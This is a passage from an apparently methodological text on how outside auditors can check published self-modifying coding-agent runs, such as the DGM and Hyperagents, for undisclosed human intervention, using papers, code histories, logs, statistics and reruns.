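It is reasonable to expect the minimum from any paper that reports a gain from self-modification. A team that claims its run had no human intervention, or attributes a particular share of the gain to the system, should publish the full version or show it to an independent evaluator. This adds little to the cost of an experiment as large as the DGM's, but the team has to start recording before the first iteration because it cannot recover states it did not save.

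## Checking a published run from its paper, code and logs

An outsider can check much of a published run without help from the team that produced it. It makes sense to start with the paper, which only takes time to read, and to do reruns only if the paper, code and logs leave questions unresolved. At each step the auditor has to consider ordinary causes as well as human intervention, because crashes, shared machines and untidy releases leave many of the same traces.

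### Count the runs that the paper implies

Checking a run starts with identifying the parts of the system that only people could change. If any of those parts differs between the start and the end of the run, a person changed it.

The auditor then lists every run that the results required. For the DGM, Zhang and colleagues report the full system and three altered versions on each of two benchmarks, which makes eight runs. A Polyglot run that used only Python tasks makes nine. The three repeats on Polyglot bring the total to at least eleven, even if the headline run was one of them. A case study on hallucination may have needed more.

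Zhang and colleagues ran each method in the Hyperagents experiments five times, which implies about 70 runs: 5 on Polyglot, 25 on paper review and robot rewards, and 40 on Olympiad grading. This total excludes the work that started from ProofAutoGrader and the side experiment on parent selection.

The released logs should contain at least as many runs as the paper reports. If there are fewer, the team may have withheld some or stored them elsewhere. Extra runs are probably trials or abandoned attempts, and releasing them is a point in the team's favour. If the totals match, the logs cover the paper's runs, but the team may have done other runs that it left out of both.

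### Compare the prompts with the seed

The next step is to search the prompts for mentions of tools, files or faults that the seed doesn't have, such as the `edit_line_ranges` warning in the DGM's Polyglot prompt. A less obvious candidate is in the SWE-bench prompt, where Zhang and colleagues tell o1 not to focus on the dependencies and environment because they are already set up. Perhaps o1 kept proposing to install packages in an earlier trial, but the researchers could also have written the line without any trial, since they had prepared the environment themselves.

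A prompt with no trace of lessons from earlier runs is weak evidence that the team learned nothing from those runs. They may have tidied the wording or put the lessons into the seed instead.

A seed adapted from a published one is easier to check. Yang and colleagues adapted the DGM's seed for SelfSearch, changing its execution loop and other parts. Comparing the two versions line by line would show what people added before the search began, but not why they added it.

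### Look through the code history and settings

A project's commit history can show when people changed the seed, a prompt or a threshold. The DGM repository that Zhang and colleagues published had five commits in August 2026, so it is unlikely to show how the prompts developed, although a short history is not suspicious in itself.

A human commit dated after the run started needs checking. It may have changed the agent or only corrected the installation instructions.

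According to Mintlify's *Experiment logs*, a documentation page with no named author, each run in the Hyperagents release has its own folder, which includes the settings that started the run and a snapshot of the initial code. If the snapshots differ, people changed the code between runs. A change to how results are printed would be harmless, but a better error handler in the improver could have helped every later run.

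An option in the code shows that people could intervene in a particular way, but not that they did. Mintlify's *Evolution loop* lists a `resume_from` setting, which continues an earlier run. This shows only that the programmers expected interruptions. If the logs show that someone used the setting, the auditor should compare the code and archive before and after the break. If neither changed, that would suggest an ordinary restart.

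According to Mintlify, other options let a run skip the small screening test or let agents edit the rule for choosing parents. A difference in settings between two runs could bias a comparison, or it could be planned. Checking this requires the recorded settings, because published runs may not use the defaults. For instance, the main function defaults to three iterations, but the published runs lasted between 50 and 200.

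### What six papers disclose

The table shows these first steps applied to six systems. "Not stated" means the paper doesn't mention something, though it may still have happened. A dash is not a claim either way.

| System | Seed printed | Prompts printed | Number of runs | Abandoned runs counted | Interventions reported | Logs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Tools and task prompt; full code in the repository | Yes, without the goals that designers wrote | One on SWE-bench, three on Polyglot, plus comparisons | Preliminary runs mentioned, number not stated | Claims none; describes monitoring | Promised in full; repository links to a folder |
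| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | Five per method | Not stated in the main text | Human oversight mentioned, actions not listed | Yes |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Code linked | Code linked | One result per system in the main comparison | One failed run of a rival system reported | – | Code linked |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Code linked | Types of change described; code linked | – | – | – | Code linked |
| SelfSearch | Described; built from the DGM's code | Aims of both lineages described | One search per model setting, with two lineages | Several pilots mentioned | Goal text revised between pilots | – |
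| Organon | Starting search rules described; code linked | – | One per task | Failed attempts count towards the budget | – | Code linked |

The table compares how much human help each team disclosed, which may be less than the team gave. SelfSearch may look more heavily guided than the others because Yang and colleagues describe revising their goal text between pilots, but another team could have done the same without reporting it.

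For the DGM, Zhang and colleagues promise full logs, including the code changes, prompts and settings for the whole archive. In the repository, they link to a folder that they describe more narrowly, as all the model output logs from "the experiments shown in the paper". Rong He matched children with their parents and goals in six DGM runs, so the public logs are detailed enough for much of the work below. The DGM paper implies that there were eleven runs, but his analysis may not have needed the rest.

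Zhang and colleagues say that all the Hyperagents logs are public. The logs come as a ZIP archive in several parts, which the reader has to join before opening it.

### Rebuild the family tree

Each Hyperagents iteration has a file that lists its number, its parent and the patches that produced it. In an example from Mintlify, iteration 5's parent is iteration 3, and the earlier patches come from iterations 1 and 3. The lineage must therefore run from the seed through 1 and 3 to 5. If iteration 3's file listed iteration 2 as its parent, the records would conflict.

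The auditor can also apply the patches to the seed in order. If the result differs from the code the next agent started with, something other than the recorded patches changed that code.

A person could also have edited a patch before the program saved it. To check, the auditor compares the patch with the saved conversation in which the improver made the change. Every edit in the patch should come from a command in that conversation. If a line has no apparent source, the auditor should rerun any scripts that the improver launched, because a script can write code that never appears in the conversation.

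Gaps and late changes are harder to interpret.

| Trace | Possible human cause | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A missing iteration number | Someone deleted an agent | The program skipped a number, or an upload failed |
| An agent without a score | Someone removed a bad result | The improver produced no change, so there was nothing to test |
| A file altered after its iteration ended | Someone edited the record | The program marked a parent as unusable after its child failed |
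| A long pause | Someone stopped the run to change it | The model provider had an outage |
| Fewer attempts than the budget allowed | Someone stopped a poor run | The agent ended the search itself |

The last innocent cause applies to Organon, because Ahmed and colleagues let the agent stop once it judges the investigation complete. The file alteration can happen in any Hyperagents run, because the program itself later changes a parent's status.

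Pauses that might reveal human intervention are hard to spot in slow runs. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and created two agents at a time, so each pair took a little over eight hours on average. Someone could have stopped the run for an hour without leaving a noticeable gap, though the same pause would stand out in a run whose iterations take 20 minutes.

A family tree can also omit an influence on an agent. In Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine, the improver sometimes compares two agents from different lineages. If only one solved the task, the program edits the one that failed, which may not be the agent it first selected. The child then joins the failed agent's lineage. A tree with one parent per child would show an unexplained switch between lineages, even though the program followed its rule.

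### Check how the run chose parents

These programs usually draw parents at random, so an auditor can't recompute each choice without the random seed, but can check whether the choices fit the stated probabilities. If an agent had a 2% chance in each of ten draws, the program would choose it three or more times in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten draws. Even a result that unlikely is only a reason to look closer, because someone who examines many agents and many stretches of a run will find some unlikely patterns by chance.

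The auditor also needs the exact rule. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe selection in Hyperagents as inversely proportional to an agent's number of working children, which sounds like the DGM's factor of 1/(1 + n). But the command-line default that Mintlify gives is

penalty = e^(−(n/8)³)

Under this rule, an agent with two children keeps 98% of its weight, compared with 33% under the DGM's rule. With eight children it keeps 37%, compared with 11%. An auditor who used the DGM's formula would find that Hyperagents returned to the same parents suspiciously often. The main text may be a loose summary. The settings saved with each run should show which rule that run used.

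A reader can also check the number of agents in a Huxley-Gödel Machine run. Wang and colleagues allow a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α were 0.6, 800 tests would allow about 55 agents. A run with many more agents would not fit the rule, although parallel jobs could push the total slightly over the limit.

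### Recompute the reported agent

A team may choose its final agent by a rule or by hand, and readers can often tell which from the saved results. Some rules don't pick the agent with the highest score. Wang and colleagues represent their uncertainty about each agent's success rate with a beta distribution, whose parameters are one plus its passes and one plus its failures. They then pick the agent whose distribution has the highest ε percentile, which penalises agents with few tests.

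If ε is 5%, an agent that passed 9 of 10 tests (90%) has a percentile of about 64%, and one that passed 48 of 60 (80%) has a percentile of about 70%. The rule chooses the second agent despite its lower raw score. A reader who saw only the raw scores might wrongly suspect that someone picked the winner by hand.

The printed formula for this rule could cause another false alarm. It maximises the regularised incomplete beta function, which gives the probability that the success rate is below ε. Taken literally, the formula would choose the weakest agent. The accompanying description requires the inverse function, so the formula is probably a notation error. The code should show which function was used.

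Partial tests can mislead in the same way. A Hyperagents agent might judge 8 of its first 10 papers correctly but fail to write any usable robot reward. It would then take no further tests on either task, and the program would treat its score on the 100 papers as 0.08. A file showing 80% for an unreported agent would therefore be consistent with the rule.

The main SelfSearch results are the easiest to check, because Yang and colleagues report the last agent in each lineage whatever its score. But their comparison with other coding agents uses only one of the two final DeepSeek agents. It reached 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. That agent had also beaten the other by one task out of 89 in the earlier test on the same benchmark. The researchers may have chosen it for that reason or decided beforehand, but a one-task lead is too small to matter much.

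### Rerun the seed and the final agent

Before paying for model calls, the auditor can regrade saved answers. The DGM repository includes the seed's logs for both benchmarks, and its instructions specify the exact version of the SWE-bench code. If the logs contain the patches the seed wrote, the auditor can check the published baseline by running the tests on those patches. A mismatch could mean that someone altered the scores, or only that a test behaves differently on another machine.

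Rerunning the agents then shows whether they still perform as reported. On 200 tasks, the difference between two independent tests has a standard error of five percentage points for an agent that solves half of them, and four points for one that solves a fifth. A rerun would therefore have to differ from the reported score by about ten points for the DGM's final agent, or about eight for the seed agent, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

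When rerun, the final agent will probably score somewhat lower than before, because the team picked it partly for a high score. The seed's score should not change on average. If the seed scores much higher than the paper reports, the published baseline may have been too low, perhaps because of a fault in the original test setup. A newer model under the same name could also raise the score.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for AI agents that try to reproduce conference papers, has sensible rules for reruns. The agent should record each rerun's command, hardware, scale relative to the original and result. If it can run only a reduced version, it must label that version "toy" and explain what prevented a full one.

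### Replay one branch

The most expensive check tests whether the improver can plausibly make an important change again. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues identify agent 24 as an innovation that led to many later ones. An auditor could rebuild its parent from the patches, give it the original improvement task and create ten new children. Each iteration of that run cost about $275 on average, including tests, so ten would cost roughly $2,750. Reading the changes without testing the children would cost less.

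If several of the children contain the same change, the improver was able to make it from that starting point. The idea could still have come from a person, because the replay uses the original task, which may contain a hint. Repeating the diagnosis as well would test that possibility.

If none of ten replays contains the change, it could still appear in up to 26% of attempts, at the usual 95% confidence limit. A search also tends to keep rare, lucky changes, so a failed replay is not evidence that a person wrote the original, but it does justify a closer look at the conversation that produced the change.

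### What logs cannot reveal

Mintlify describes the file for each Hyperagents iteration as holding everything needed to resume, replay or analyse a run. The fields it lists cover what the program did, but none is for recording an operator's action or the reason for it.

Logs also begin too late to show some of the human work. The DGM's preliminary runs influenced a threshold, but logs of the "experiments shown in the paper" may omit them. Bills from the model provider could help reveal such runs, because they are dated and the team cannot easily alter them. If spending far exceeded the cost of the published runs, there were probably unpublished ones, though the same account may have paid for unrelated projects.

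People can carry lessons from one run to the next without intervening in either. Before the Hyperagents experiments, their lead researcher had seen a DGM run replace its whole-file editor, and the Hyperagents seed started with one that made finer-grained edits. She and her colleagues may have applied what they learned from that run, or they may have chosen a common design. A reader can't tell which from the Hyperagents logs, because they made the choice before the first iteration.

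The model may also have learned a design from published work. Yang and colleagues report that in the SelfSearch run with GPT, one lineage added exact-text replacement in its first generation and line-range viewing in its second, and the other added both a generation later. The DGM paper had already described both improvements, so the DGM code in the seed could have led the model to reproduce them from its training data.

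There are simpler explanations. The model could have learned about such editors from other software, as in the DGM's own run, and the second lineage could read the first one's records. A log shows the model's stated reason for a change, but not where the idea came from. To test whether the model recognised the DGM's code, an auditor could rename and reorganise the seed until it no longer resembled the DGM, then repeat the first few generations. If the same tools appeared just as quickly, the model did not need to recognise the code, although it could still be relying on editors from other software.
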